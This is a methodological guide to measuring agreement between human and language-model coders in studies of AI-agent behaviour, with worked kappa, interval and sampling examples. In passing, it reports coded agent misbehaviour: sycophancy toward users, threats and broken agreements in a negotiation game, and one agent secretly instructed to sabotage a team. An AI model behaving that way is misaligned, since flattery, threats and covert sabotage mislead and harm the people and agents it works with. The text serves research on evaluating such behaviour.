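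The model and the researcher agreed on sycophancy in 94.7% of these conversations, with a PABAK of 0.90 and a κ of 0.64. For validation, a separate label for enthusiastic praise of the user's insight, agreement and PABAK were the same but κ was 0.00. The published prevalences and error counts explain the difference in κ.

| | Sycophancy | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 17 | 18 |
| Only the researcher says yes | 1 | 0 |
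| Only the model says yes | 0 | 1 |
| Both say no | 1 | 0 |
| κ | 0.64 | 0.00 |

In both columns, the coders disagree about one conversation. The whole difference in κ comes from another conversation, which both coders considered free of sycophancy. A second human coder labelled the same 19 conversations and found sycophancy in all of them. The model's κ with this coder was 0.00, although they agreed on 89.5% of conversations. The two human coders agreed with each other on 18 of 19, and their κ was also 0.

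Since "no" is the rare answer here, researchers need negative agreement, the equivalent of positive agreement for "no" answers. It is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 between the model and the primary researcher, and 0 between the model and the second coder.

Frantzi and colleagues describe the agreement on sycophancy as substantial and consider Gemini reliable enough to code the rest. The test supports their finding that sycophancy was very common. It gives weaker support to their comparison between conditions, in which 98.2% of conversations were sycophantic when the model had no assigned stance and about 87% when it had to defend one. By these percentages, Gemini coded about 40 conversations as free of sycophancy, and the comparison depends on them. The test set contained only two conversations that Gemini had coded that way. One human coder agreed with Gemini on one of these, and the other agreed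 on neither.

### Rounds with several labels

More than one of Yao and colleagues' five core labels can apply to a round, so a coder's answer for each round is a set of labels. If coder A marks a round as withdrawal and broken agreement, and coder B marks it only as withdrawal, researchers can score their agreement in several ways.

| Method | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 0 | The sets are not identical |
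| Label by label (Hamming agreement) | 0.80 | The coders gave the same answer on four of five labels |
| Overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.50 | They share one of the two labels that either used |
| Overlap with a penalty (MASI) | 0.33 | The Jaccard score loses a third because one set is only part of the other |

Exact-set agreement is strict. If coders agreed on 90% of rounds for each of five labels, and their disagreements were unrelated across labels, they would choose the same set in only 59% of rounds. Researchers can correct this figure for chance by treating each possible set as its own category, which makes 32 categories for five labels. But this treats two sets that differ by one label as disagreeing just as much as two sets with nothing in common. Krippendorff's α can avoid this by using one of the other scores to weight each disagreement.

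Label-by-label scoring counts a label that both coders left out as an agreement. This is reasonable if both considered every label, but it makes agreement look high when the list of labels is long. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences and never used 20 of the types.

| Measure | All 31 types | The 11 types used |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement per label | 0.914 | 0.758 |
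| κ based on pooled rates | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| AC1 | 0.903 | 0.646 |
| PABAK | 0.828 | 0.515 |

Overlap scores such as MASI and Jaccard don't count labels that both coders left out, but they require a rule for rounds that neither coder labelled. They also don't correct for chance, so coders who apply common labels freely can score well without reading closely.

A single figure for the whole scheme can hide a weak category. Menzner and Leidner show that a κ pooled over all labels is an average of the separate kappas, with each label weighted by 2π(1 − π). In the invented data, withdrawal has nine times the weight of threats. Combining their kappas of 0.66 and 0.38 gives 0.63, which barely reflects the poor agreement on threats. Reporting one figure per category avoids this and suits a study that draws conclusions about each behaviour separately. If the conclusions concern combinations, such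 as withdrawal after a broken agreement in the same round, the researchers also need to know how often coders found the same combination.

### Confidence intervals and linked rounds

The coders read only a sample of rounds, and another sample would have given a different κ. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The large-sample formula that Gwet gives for κ produces an interval from 0.55 to 0.77 for withdrawal and from about 0 to 0.77 for threats. The 200 rounds are enough to show that agreement on withdrawal is much better than chance, but not whether the coders agree well or hardly at all on threats.

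The interval for AC1 on threats is far narrower, at 0.94 to 0.99, but it doesn't rule out guessing. Coders who guessed at the same rate would have an expected AC1 of 0.95, which is inside the interval.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. In Gwet's simulations with 20 units and a prevalence of 95%, the variance formula for κ gave about a fifth of the true variance. Tests of this size are common, such as the one with 19 voice conversations.

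*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) shows how much sample size matters. Three annotators worked in pairs to decide whether articles met the study's definition of economic policy uncertainty.

| Annotators | Articles | κ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 0.47 | 0.16–0.73 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 0.83 | 0.62–1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.74–1.00 |
| All pairs | 120 | 0.74 | 0.60–0.85 |

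Yao and colleagues also used 40 rounds to compare their final labels with human labels, so the κ for each category in that test could be similarly uncertain.

The usual formulas assume that each unit is a separate random draw. Klein notes that Gwet's framework, too, covers only simple random sampling. Rounds of the negotiation game don't meet this condition, because four come from each game. If the agents settle into a habit that one coder considers withdrawal and the other a sensible compromise, the coders may disagree in all four rounds for the same reason, which is closer to one disagreement than to four.

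Suppose the 200 rounds come from 50 complete games. If all rounds within each game receive the same pair of answers, the sample contains only 50 independent cases. The margin of error then doubles, and the interval for withdrawal widens from 0.55–0.77 to about 0.43–0.88. Usually the rounds of a game are only partly alike, so the correct interval lies between these two.

Researchers can estimate it with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples. Menzner and Leidner advise that the resampling should follow the structure of the study, which here means drawing whole games:

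1. Draw 50 games at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all four rounds of each drawn game, with both coders' answers, and calculate κ.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For a rare label, resampling single rounds can give a very different result from resampling whole games. The coders agreed on only two threats. If a program draws single rounds, about 13% of the new samples will contain neither threat. If both threats occurred in one game and the program draws whole games, about 36% will contain neither. Resampling rounds would hide how much the result depends on that game.

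An interval of this kind still applies only to the coders who took part. Klein describes a way to include uncertainty about coders, which is to leave out one coder at a time and recalculate. This requires at least three coders. In the Polish study, κ ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 depending on the pair of coders. If the study had used only the pair with a κ of 0.90, its researchers would have reported excellent agreement and had no sign that another coder might read the same rules differently.

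## Training coders, revising disputed rules and reporting agreement

Low agreement can mean that a rule is unclear, or that the coders haven't learned it yet. To find out which, researchers first have the coders practise on transcripts set aside for the purpose, then label a sample independently. The researchers look at which categories the coders confused, rewrite the rules responsible and have the coders label a fresh sample. They calculate agreement on this second sample before the coders settle their disagreements.

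### Practice coding

In practice coding, coders label the same transcripts independently, then compare their answers and explain them to each other. A trainer for the negotiation game could pick a clear withdrawal, a clear partition and a round in which an agent gives up the stone out of fear and its partner accepts the offer. A coder can label the first two correctly from the category names alone, but the third tests whether the coder has read the exclusion rule for agreed splits.

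Written guidance can prepare coders for borderline cases. In *The Collaboration Tax*, four experts answered four yes/no questions about conversations in which two agents each saw half of a puzzle. One question was whether every claim could be traced to something an agent had been shown or told. The experts' guideline contained definitions, worked examples from real transcripts and a list of borderline cases. Under the guideline, for instance, a wrong final answer was not by itself an untraceable claim. The guideline also included a reminder to judge each question separately, since a coder who has found one fault in a conversation may start to see others.

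Coders can still disagree often after short training. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models react when a user pushes them, the codebook's author trained two student assistants. Each student received the codebook and a one-page sheet and spent about 45 minutes going over a worked example. The three then coded 50 new transcripts and reached an α of 0.46. This figure is low but useful, because someone who downloads the codebook will have had even less help.

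Other studies repeat the exercise. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), three coders did three rounds of coding on 289 messages set aside for practice, and their agreement rose as they developed a shared way of coding. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which studies how people respond to personalised scenarios about policy risks, also used three rounds. Its two raters revised the codebook after each round, finalised it once they agreed on how to apply it, and then coded further responses without discussing them.

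Part of such a rise in agreement can come from what coders tell each other rather than from better rules, so trainers should add everything they explain aloud to the codebook.

### Finding the confused categories

Coders have to label the first real sample independently, without seeing each other's labels or a model's. For two kinds of label in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of people's sessions with coding agents, the second annotator reviewed 100 labels that the first had already assigned, and either accepted or changed them. Catching mistakes this way takes little effort, but people readily accept a plausible answer already in front of them, so the measured agreement is likely to be too high.

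A κ for each category shows which categories the coders disagree on, but not which labels they chose instead. A confusion matrix shows this in a table that compares one coder's choices with the other's. If more than one label can apply to a round, as in the negotiation study, each coder also needs to pick one main label per round. Here is an invented example with 100 rounds.

| | B: withdrawal | B: partition-setting | B: repair | B: none |
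|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: withdrawal | 20 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| A: partition-setting | 1 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| A: repair | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| A: none | 2 | 1 | 2 | 21 |

The coders chose the same main label in 73 of the 100 rounds, and κ is 0.64. In nine of the 27 disagreements, A chose withdrawal and B chose partition. The reverse happened only once, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the confusion between these two categories. A probably counts a split as a withdrawal when an agent proposed it out of fear, while B applies the exclusion rule. The researchers should reread those nine rounds before they revise any other rule.

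*SWE-chat* publishes its confusion matrices. Other studies describe coders' disagreements in words, and often report that coders mixed up neighbouring categories. For example, the three coders of teachers' messages mostly disagreed between codes with similar meanings and agreed more on the broad headings above them.

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) study four agents that cook soup together in a video game, one of which has secret instructions to misbehave. Two annotators coded the agents' messages in three ways: whether a message blamed the misbehaving agent, whether it described the problem, gave an instruction or appealed to a norm, and whether it concerned the speaker's own actions or someone else's. Agreement was lowest on the second, with a κ of 0.74, and most of the disagreement was over whether a message was a description or an instruction. A message like "the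 pot is jammed, can you take over" is both, but the annotators had to choose one.

This matters for the study's main result, which is that teams recover better when one message both blames the right agent and describes the problem. Such messages often also contain a request. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the lower κ limits how precisely they can count these messages, but they consider the differences between conditions large enough to hold despite this. With separate yes/no questions for description and instruction, coders would not have had to choose between the two.

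### One disputed category

*Repair or Resample?* gives the most detailed public record of such a dispute. Its researchers ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 attempts failed. To code the failures, they adapted four overlapping categories from MAST. After practising on examples with known answers, three annotators independently labelled all 536.

| Category | Fleiss' κ | 95% interval | All three agreed |
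|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a constraint of the task | 0.696 | 0.617–0.769 | 90.9% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 | 0.306–0.440 | 68.8% |
| Left a problem unresolved | 0.718 | 0.671–0.764 | 79.3% |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.688 | 0.628–0.745 | 82.6% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.574 | 0.535–0.612 | 52.2% |

Three of the categories did about equally well. Repetition is harder to code because an agent that loads the same page twice may be stuck, or may be sensibly trying again after an error. The researchers therefore added a rule that the agent must repeat itself, in the same or an equivalent way, after the transcript has shown that its plan cannot work. A first failure doesn't count, nor does one justified retry, a retry with new information or a real change of approach. If the agent is blocked but doesn't repeat itself, the case belongs under unresolved problems.

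That rule is good in principle because it specifies the point from which repetition counts and assigns the remaining cases to another category. But it may not address the main source of disagreement. A fourth annotator, who saw all the evidence and could overrule the other three, added the repetition label in 86 cases where none of them had used it. The published agreement figures imply that each of the three applied the label to about 21% of failures on average. In the final data, 288 of 536 failures (54%) have the label.

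The fourth annotator evidently thought the others had used the label too rarely, yet most of the new rule lists things that do not qualify. One part could lead coders to use the label more often, because it counts equivalent behaviour as repetition. Under that part, an agent that asks for the same page in five different ways is repeating itself, which a coder looking for identical actions would miss.

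It is unclear whether the rule helps. All the agreement figures come from the three original sets of labels, which prompted the rule and so can't test it. The paper leaves broader independent re-annotation to future work.

A test would be fairly easy to arrange, because one of the two collections contained 91 tasks that the researchers did not use. Running all three systems on these tasks would yield about 250 new failures if the systems failed as often as before. Some coders could label these failures with the old wording and others with the new. If only the new wording were tested, a higher κ might just mean that the new failures were easier to code.

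### Agreement on fresh cases

Coders can always make a rule fit the cases that prompted it. In the invented matrix, the rule "when in doubt, do what B did" would settle all nine disputed rounds and raise κ from 0.64 to 0.76, but it would be useless on new rounds. A sensible rule would also raise agreement on the old rounds, so that increase can't show whether a rule will work on new ones.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, came closer to a proper test. They coded 1,196 failures of AI agents reported on the software platform GitHub and 397 described in research papers. They assigned each failure one of 65 types and labelled where responsibility lay, the stage of work and the ability involved. In a pilot, κ was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of unclear borderline cases. They then refined the codebook and froze it. Under the final rules, for example, coders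 choose the stage where the fault entered or, if the evidence doesn't show that, the first stage where it is visible.

A second person then trained on separate material and coded 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from papers, without seeing any earlier labels. Kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the label and the source.

The new rules may not explain the whole improvement, because the second coder also had 14 years of experience in computer science and had been trained separately. The failures were new to this coder, but they came from the same collection the researchers had used to develop their list of types. Li and colleagues also coded 69 failures from 12 more recent papers after the list was final, to see whether it still covered everything. A second coder could have coded these as well, to test agreement on failures not used to develop the list.

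### Settling disagreements

Researchers usually need one final label per unit, and they can settle disagreements between coders in several ways. A majority vote is quick but needs an odd number of coders. Coders can also discuss each case until they agree. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of errors that models make when repairing programs, two annotators did this in person with two more experienced authors, and a label became final only when both annotators accepted it. In such discussions, the junior person may give in. A third option is to let someone who wasn't involved decide, as Heo and colleagues did.

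The fourth annotator in *Repair or Resample?* had more freedom than most adjudicators and often departed from the majority. Each annotation consisted of the categories, the main category and the point where the failure began. In 214 cases, two of the first three annotators gave identical annotations and the third differed. The fourth sided with the majority in 124 of these, sided with the minority in 48 and wrote a new annotation in 42, so a majority vote would have produced a different result in 90. The fourth also changed 23 of the 210 annotations on which the first three had agreed completely.

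This can improve the data, since three people can make the same mistake, but it also makes the final labels depend heavily on one person. In 100 of the 536 cases, the final annotation matched none of the original three. Agreement among those three is weak evidence of how reliable the final labels are, and the labels could be more or less reliable than it suggests. Measuring their reliability would require a second adjudicator to work through a sample of the same cases without seeing the first one's decisions.

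### Why the figure comes before adjudication

The three coders in *Conduct Under Pressure* had an α of 0.46 before adjudication and 0.79 afterwards, on the same 50 transcripts. An α calculated after adjudication mostly measures how thoroughly coders discussed their differences, and would be 1 if they resolved them all.

The agreement figure from before discussion also applies to the rest of the data. Studies often have two coders label a small sample and one coder label everything else. That one coder has no one to discuss the labels with, so the remaining labels are only as consistent as the two coders' labels were before they talked.

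*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* reports initial agreement of κ = 0.82 for one kind of error and κ = 0.49 for another. After the meetings, no disagreement remained on either, so a reader who saw only the later result would not have learned that one label was much harder to apply.

Researchers sometimes change labels long after coding ends. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of experiments that swap out parts of agents, records such corrections in a separate list and leaves the original outputs and agreement figures unchanged. It also reports a problem that few readers would have noticed from a κ alone. In one of its two sets of coding, the instructions changed after the first 100 of 208 assignments, and the researchers couldn't fully establish which version the other set had used. They warn that their agreement figures therefore don't represent independent human coding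 under uniform conditions.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents add features to the same program. A language model labelled the pairs' failures using a list of ten symptoms, such as duplicated work or a broken commitment. To check the model's labels, human experts independently labelled 50 randomly chosen runs, and they matched the model on 48. This brings the table to five studies, all of which report some form of agreement.

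| Study | Who was compared | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repair or Resample?* | Three people | All 536 failures | Fleiss' κ 0.37–0.72 per category, 0.57 for the exact set |
| Li and colleagues | Two people | 150 failures from GitHub, 80 from papers | Cohen's κ 0.61–0.79 |
| Heo and colleagues | Two people | Messages in 81 of 270 episodes | Cohen's κ 0.74–0.89 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four people | 100 conversations, half of them successful | Fleiss' κ 0.40–0.69 |
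| Khatua and colleagues | People and a model | 50 runs | 96% matches |

The results measure different things, although *CooperBench* seems to rank first and *Repair or Resample?* last. *CooperBench* gives no figure for agreement between people, and its 96% match rate (48 of 50 runs; 95% interval 86% to 99%) is not corrected for chance. Correction would make little difference if the runs were spread over all ten symptoms, but if 90% of them had the same symptom, κ would be about 0.78. In *Repair or Resample?*, pairs of annotators agreed on constraint violations 94% of the time, but κ was 0.70 because the label was so common.

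The tasks also differed in difficulty. Heo's annotators read short chat messages, while the experts in *The Collaboration Tax* had to notice every invented value in long chains of reasoning. Missing one value is enough to change the answer, and the question about invented values had the lowest κ, at 0.398. *The Collaboration Tax* also selected conversations so that both answers occurred for every question, which tends to raise κ compared with a random sample in which one answer is rare.

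Figures are comparable only within a study, where the same people coded the same material. The four pairs that meet this condition show which categories need work.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers judge κ by a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists its levels of agreement as slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Krippendorff is stricter. He usually advises researchers to rely on data with an α of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an α between 0.667 and 0.80.

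The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same score. The second coder in Li and colleagues' study reached a κ of 0.65 on the type of GitHub failure. Landis and Koch class this as "substantial" agreement, but it is slightly below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. However, Krippendorff's limits are for α, which can differ slightly from κ.

These limits were not calculated. Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary, and Krippendorff says the right level depends on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Someone checking whether withdrawal is roughly twice as common under strong conflict can tolerate more disagreement than someone who will retrain a model on every round labelled as a threat.

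Papers still use the names, sometimes incorrectly. *The Collaboration Tax* calls its agreement of 0.398 moderate but sets the lower limit for moderate at 0.40, so by its own scale the agreement is only fair. Heo and colleagues cite Landis and Koch for a lower limit of 0.70 for substantial agreement, although that band starts at 0.61. Neither error changes a result, but both show how little the names add to the numbers. The interval for repeated or stalled progress, 0.306 to 0.440, also covers parts of two bands, so no single name fits it.

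### How many units to code twice

Researchers often double-code a fixed share of the data, such as 10% or, in Heo and colleagues' case, 30% of episodes. But the precision of κ depends much more on the number of units than on the share. Ten percent of the 2,880 negotiation rounds is 288, which is plenty for a common label, but 10% of a 200-round study is only 20, which is far too few for a useful estimate.

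For the invented withdrawal labels, with their κ of 0.66, the usual approximation gives these intervals.

| Rounds coded twice | 95% interval for κ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43–0.88 |
| 100 | 0.50–0.82 |
| 200 | 0.55–0.77 |
| 400 | 0.58–0.74 |
| 800 | 0.60–0.71 |

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the width of the interval. Researchers can choose the widest interval they would accept and work out how many rounds it requires, adding more if several rounds come from the same game.

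Rare behaviour needs a different calculation, because it depends on the number of cases the coders could disagree about. Yao and colleagues checked 40 rounds from only 10 games. Human coders marked partition-setting in 10% of those rounds, so the check's evidence about recognising a partition comes from about four rounds.

For the invented threats, which were rarer still, positive agreement was 0.40. If one coder had changed a single "no" to match the other's "yes", it would have risen to 0.55. With ten times as many threats, or 50, the same change would raise it only from 0.40 to 0.42. But at a prevalence of 2.5%, finding that many takes about 2,000 randomly chosen rounds.

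### Sampling rare behaviour

Searching for likely cases first takes less work. Suppose that 72 of the 2,880 rounds contain a threat. A deliberately broad search, by keyword or with a language model, flags 300 rounds, including 60 of these 72. The coders then label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged rounds, mixed together so that they can't tell which is which. They will see about 20 threats, compared with about five in 200 random rounds.

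Unflagged rounds are included because the search may miss a particular kind of threat, such as a polite one. This is a weak safeguard, though, because a sample of 100 will probably contain none of the 12 threats left among the 2,580 unflagged rounds.

The κ from such a sample doesn't apply to the data as a whole. If each coder finds 80% of threats and wrongly reports one in 2% of other rounds, κ will be about 0.62 when a tenth of the rounds contain a threat, and 0.39 in a random sample where 2.5% do. To estimate κ for the full data, researchers weight each sampled round by the number of rounds it represents, which is three for a flagged round and about 26 for an unflagged one. The estimate is unstable because one disagreement among the unflagged rounds counts as much as nearly nine among the flagged ones. It's best to report the weighted κ together with the plain counts from each group.

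*The As-If Machine* shows why it is useful to include randomly chosen responses when checking agreement. A language model found positive cases for practice, and two people then coded 200 responses, 100 of them chosen at random. Agreement was lower on the random responses, with an excellent κ of 0.80 but an interval from 0.56 to 0.96, which is wide enough to include much weaker agreement.

### The case for negotiated agreement

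Some qualitative researchers don't calculate agreement at all. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 people who had chatted with an AI companion for about a month, and studied who seemed to control the conversations. Two researchers coded every interview independently, then discussed each code until they agreed. They were still working out what their categories meant, and they considered this negotiation "more valuable than statistical agreement measures".

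Kappa treats a disagreement as an error by at least one coder, but in early work a disagreement may reveal a problem with a category, for example that "control" covers both choosing a topic and refusing to answer. Two researchers who argue about an interview may end up with a better category than either had before. Training them until they give the same answers could suppress the differences they need to discuss. A high kappa can simply mean that both have learned the same narrow reading.

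*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of 36 interviews with people who use language models, gives a more technical reason for not reporting agreement. Its codes were decided by consensus, so there were no independent classifications to compare. That is true of the finished codes, but two researchers had first coded a sample of the interviews independently, as Yun and colleagues did with all of theirs. Both teams could have calculated initial agreement from the labels they already had, then negotiated as they did.

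The stronger reply is that readers can judge a set of ideas from the quotations, but when a study counts, they also need to know whether other people would have counted the same way. Yun and colleagues report, for instance, that 12 of 22 participants changed their behaviour in response to the chatbot. When two coders talk until they agree, their agreement can't show whether a third would also have found 12.

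Negotiation also becomes impractical with large datasets. Two researchers can discuss 22 interviews line by line, but not 2,880 rounds, so the codebook eventually has to be clear enough to use without their discussion. Researchers can therefore negotiate while they develop the categories, then measure agreement once they start counting. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends a similar sequence, in which researchers code a small random sample by hand, review the disagreements and difficult cases, and revise the codebook before anyone labels the full data. According to the paper, this step is necessary whether people or models label the rest.

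### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in any study that counts coded behaviour:

- the full codebook, its version number, and when the researchers froze it
- who the coders were, whether they had helped write the rules, and how they trained
- what the coders could see, including outcomes, private reasoning and anyone else's labels
- how many units two or more people coded, how many separate games or episodes these came from, and how the researchers chose them
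- whether any of those units had served for practice or for revising the rules
- for each category, how often both coders said yes, only one did, or neither did
- for each category, the exact name of the agreement measure, its value before adjudication, and an interval that allows for linked units
- which categories the coders confused with each other
- how the coders settled disagreements, who had the last word, and how many final labels none of the original coders had proposed
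- agreement between people, listed separately from agreement between people and a model
- every rule that changed after the agreement test, and whether anyone tested the new wording on fresh cases
- the original labels of each coder, so that others can calculate a different measure
- if there is no agreement figure, the reason, and how the researchers reached consensus

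## Language models as coders

Yao and colleagues had language models label all 2,880 rounds of the negotiation game, then checked the models' labels against human labels for 40 of the rounds. Researchers call a language model used this way an LLM judge. It needs the same tests as a human coder and some extra ones. For instance, two models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

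### From codebook to prompt

For each game in the negotiation study, the general judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a fixed set of instructions and a complete record of the game. The instructions contained the general rules for labelling and the entries for all eight labels. A program built them from the codebook file to keep the two consistent. The record included the conversation, purchases, rewards and outcomes of all four rounds.

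The judge had to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with true or false for every label in every round. It made 32 of these decisions per game and, for the three auxiliary tags, also named the agents responsible. The instructions require an entry for every round even when no label applies, so a missing answer can't be mistaken for a "no". A program can also reject contradictory answers, such as one that marks a threat as true but names no agent who made it.

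Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, gave their judges much less text at a time. The paper, published in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, audits an agent built on GPT-4o that talked with people about their career plans. The prompt contained a short role description, the codebook the human coders had used, and worked examples on which both human coders had agreed, followed by a single turn to label and the two turns before it. For each of the agent's turns, the judge returned a 0 or 1 for each of nine kinds of move, such as praise, advice or a demand to decide. The researchers froze the prompt and set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero.

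A language model that judges a whole game, rather than three turns, can detect that an agent has broken a promise made an hour earlier. But if it misinterprets the game, the error may affect several of its 32 answers.

### Labels kept apart for testing

Researchers calibrate a judge by comparing its labels with human ones. They need three separate sets of human-labelled units: a few as worked examples in the prompt, some for testing and revising the prompt, and the rest for a final test. If someone rewrites a prompt after every mistake, it will eventually fit the particular transcripts used to revise it, so Farjam, Meyer and Lohkamp (2026) recommend separate sets in *A practical guide and case study on how to instruct LLMs*.

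Choosing a model also uses up test data. Yao and colleagues ran two judges on the same 40 held-out rounds and kept the higher-scoring one for each label. For withdrawal, Gemini reached a κ of 0.40 and Claude Opus 4.6, with its specialised instructions, reached 0.70. The figures were 0.12 and 0.30 for repair, and 0.25 and 0.45 for voluntary disclosure, so they used Opus for all three. If two judges are equally good, one will still score higher on 40 rounds by luck, and the winner's κ will on average be up to about 0.07 too high. The gap for withdrawal is much larger than this bias. Gemini found 7 of the 17 withdrawals that people had marked, and Opus found 15. But the researchers would have needed another set of rounds to get an unbiased figure for the chosen judge.

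### What 40 rounds can establish

The 40 rounds came from 10 games. Yao and colleagues report κ and how often people and judges used each label, which is enough to calculate the number of shared labels.

| Label | Judge | People say yes | Judge says yes | Both say yes | κ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | Gemini | 16 | 15 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.26–0.80 |
| Broken agreement | Gemini | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.33–0.92 |
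| Withdrawal | Opus | 17 | 19 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.48–0.92 |
| Partition-setting | Gemini | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.07–1.00 |
| Repair | Opus | 6 | 16 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.04–0.56 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Opus | 20 | 29 | 19 | 0.45 | 0.20–0.70 |
| Appeal to fairness | Gemini | 8 | 11 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Threat | Gemini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.38–1.00 |

Kappa is about 0.40 or higher for every label except repair. The intervals treat the rounds as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

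The sample is large enough to show that Opus recognises withdrawal far better than chance. It shows very little about partitions and threats, because each κ depends on two shared cases. The threat label has the highest κ in the table, but that κ would have fallen to about 0.47 if Gemini had missed one of the two threats.

A small sample can still show that a judge is biased in one direction. Opus and the human coders disagreed about repair in 12 rounds, and in 11 of them only Opus coded a repair. Likewise, only Opus coded disclosure in 10 of the 11 disagreements about it. Chance is unlikely to produce such uneven splits, so Opus probably applies both labels more readily than people do. Researchers can correct their counts for this kind of bias, but they need more than 40 rounds to estimate its size.

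The disclosure tag suggests how unstable these figures are. The judge also recorded whether each agent had disclosed something, using the same rules for both. Opus matched the human answer for agent A in 24 of the 40 rounds (κ = 0.21) and for agent B in 33 (κ = 0.66). The agents' situations differ somewhat, because only B loses its memory in some games, but much of the gap may be due to chance.

The 40 test rounds also seem to have less partition-setting and more withdrawal than the full data. Gemini marked partition-setting in 7.5% of the test rounds and 25.8% of all rounds, while Opus marked withdrawal in 47.5% of the test rounds and 32.6% of all rounds. Since κ depends on how common a label is, it could be higher or lower for the full data.

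Yao and colleagues report no figure for agreement between human coders. Without one, a κ of 0.30 for repair could mean that Opus is a poor judge of repair, or that two people using the same codebook would agree no better. They call the judges' labels exploratory and base their main results on rewards and overdraws, which is reasonable given how lightly the labels were tested.

### Accuracy and κ for MAST's judge

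An earlier LLM judge agreed with human experts much more closely. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the paper that introduced the MAST taxonomy, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model label transcripts with the taxonomy's 14 failure modes. Its labels matched the experts' in 94% of decisions, with a κ of 0.77.

The accuracy figure is inflated because most failure modes are absent from any one transcript. The judge found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct. Combined with the accuracy, these figures imply that people marked a failure mode as present in only about 16% of decisions. A judge that always answered "no" would have reached 84% accuracy, with a κ of 0.

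o1 did much worse without worked examples, finding only 62% of the failures, with a κ of 0.58. The paper pools all 14 modes in both cases, so a reader can't tell whether the judge was weak on some of them. The test transcripts came from the exercises in which annotators had discussed and refined the definitions, so the human labels were probably clearer than labels from a first reading would be.

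The paper also reports a κ of 0.79 on two agent systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy. The introduction presents this figure as a test of the judge, but a later section describes it as agreement between people. If the later section is right, nobody has shown how well the judge works on new systems. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so the result is mainly useful as early evidence that worked examples help.

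### Keeping only shared labels

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (April 2026) puts several language models in a group chat to plan a project and tests whether they take on different roles. Two judges from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each coded all 13,786 messages for six kinds of behaviour, and the study counts a behaviour only where both judges coded it.

This rule removes many false labels, but it also lowers the counts, some more than others. If each judge gives a label to a share p of the messages, both give it to a share p² + κp(1 − p). Suppose each judge gives each of two labels to 20% of messages. The kappas below are the study's values for its most and least reliable labels.

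| Label | κ between judges | Both judges | At least one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message without content | 0.94 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Agreement with a named agent | 0.70 | 15.2% | 24.8% |

Either judge alone would report the two behaviours as equally common. When only shared labels count, the first appears a quarter more common than the second, only because the judges agree on it more often. The study repeated its analysis with every label that at least one judge had given, and its main conclusions held, including that groups of different models behave less alike than groups of copies. This check takes little work, and any study that keeps only shared labels should do it.

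A person also coded 609 of the messages. The study compares that person's labels only with Gemini's, not with the final shared labels, so the reliability of the labels it used is unmeasured.

| Behaviour | κ between the two models | κ between the person and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Short message without content | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reference to an agent that has crashed | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Comment on the conversation itself | 0.77 | 0.56 |
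| Names two or more technologies | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gives a task to a named agent | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Agreement with a named agent | 0.70 | 0.69 |

For two behaviours, the models agreed with each other much more than Gemini agreed with the human coder. The models may share an interpretation that people would reject, but with only one human coder, that person's interpretation could equally be the unusual one.

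There is better evidence of an error in the label for crashed agents. In most groups, one agent ran on a model that the host had retired, so it produced only error messages. The label was for messages in which other agents noticed its absence or took over its work. While coding by hand, the human annotator found that messages addressed to everyone by name had also received the label, just because the crashed agent was on the list. The study then removed such messages with a simple program, which it applied to every coder's file. This suggests that the mistake was not limited to one model. The κ values in the table were calculated after this correction.

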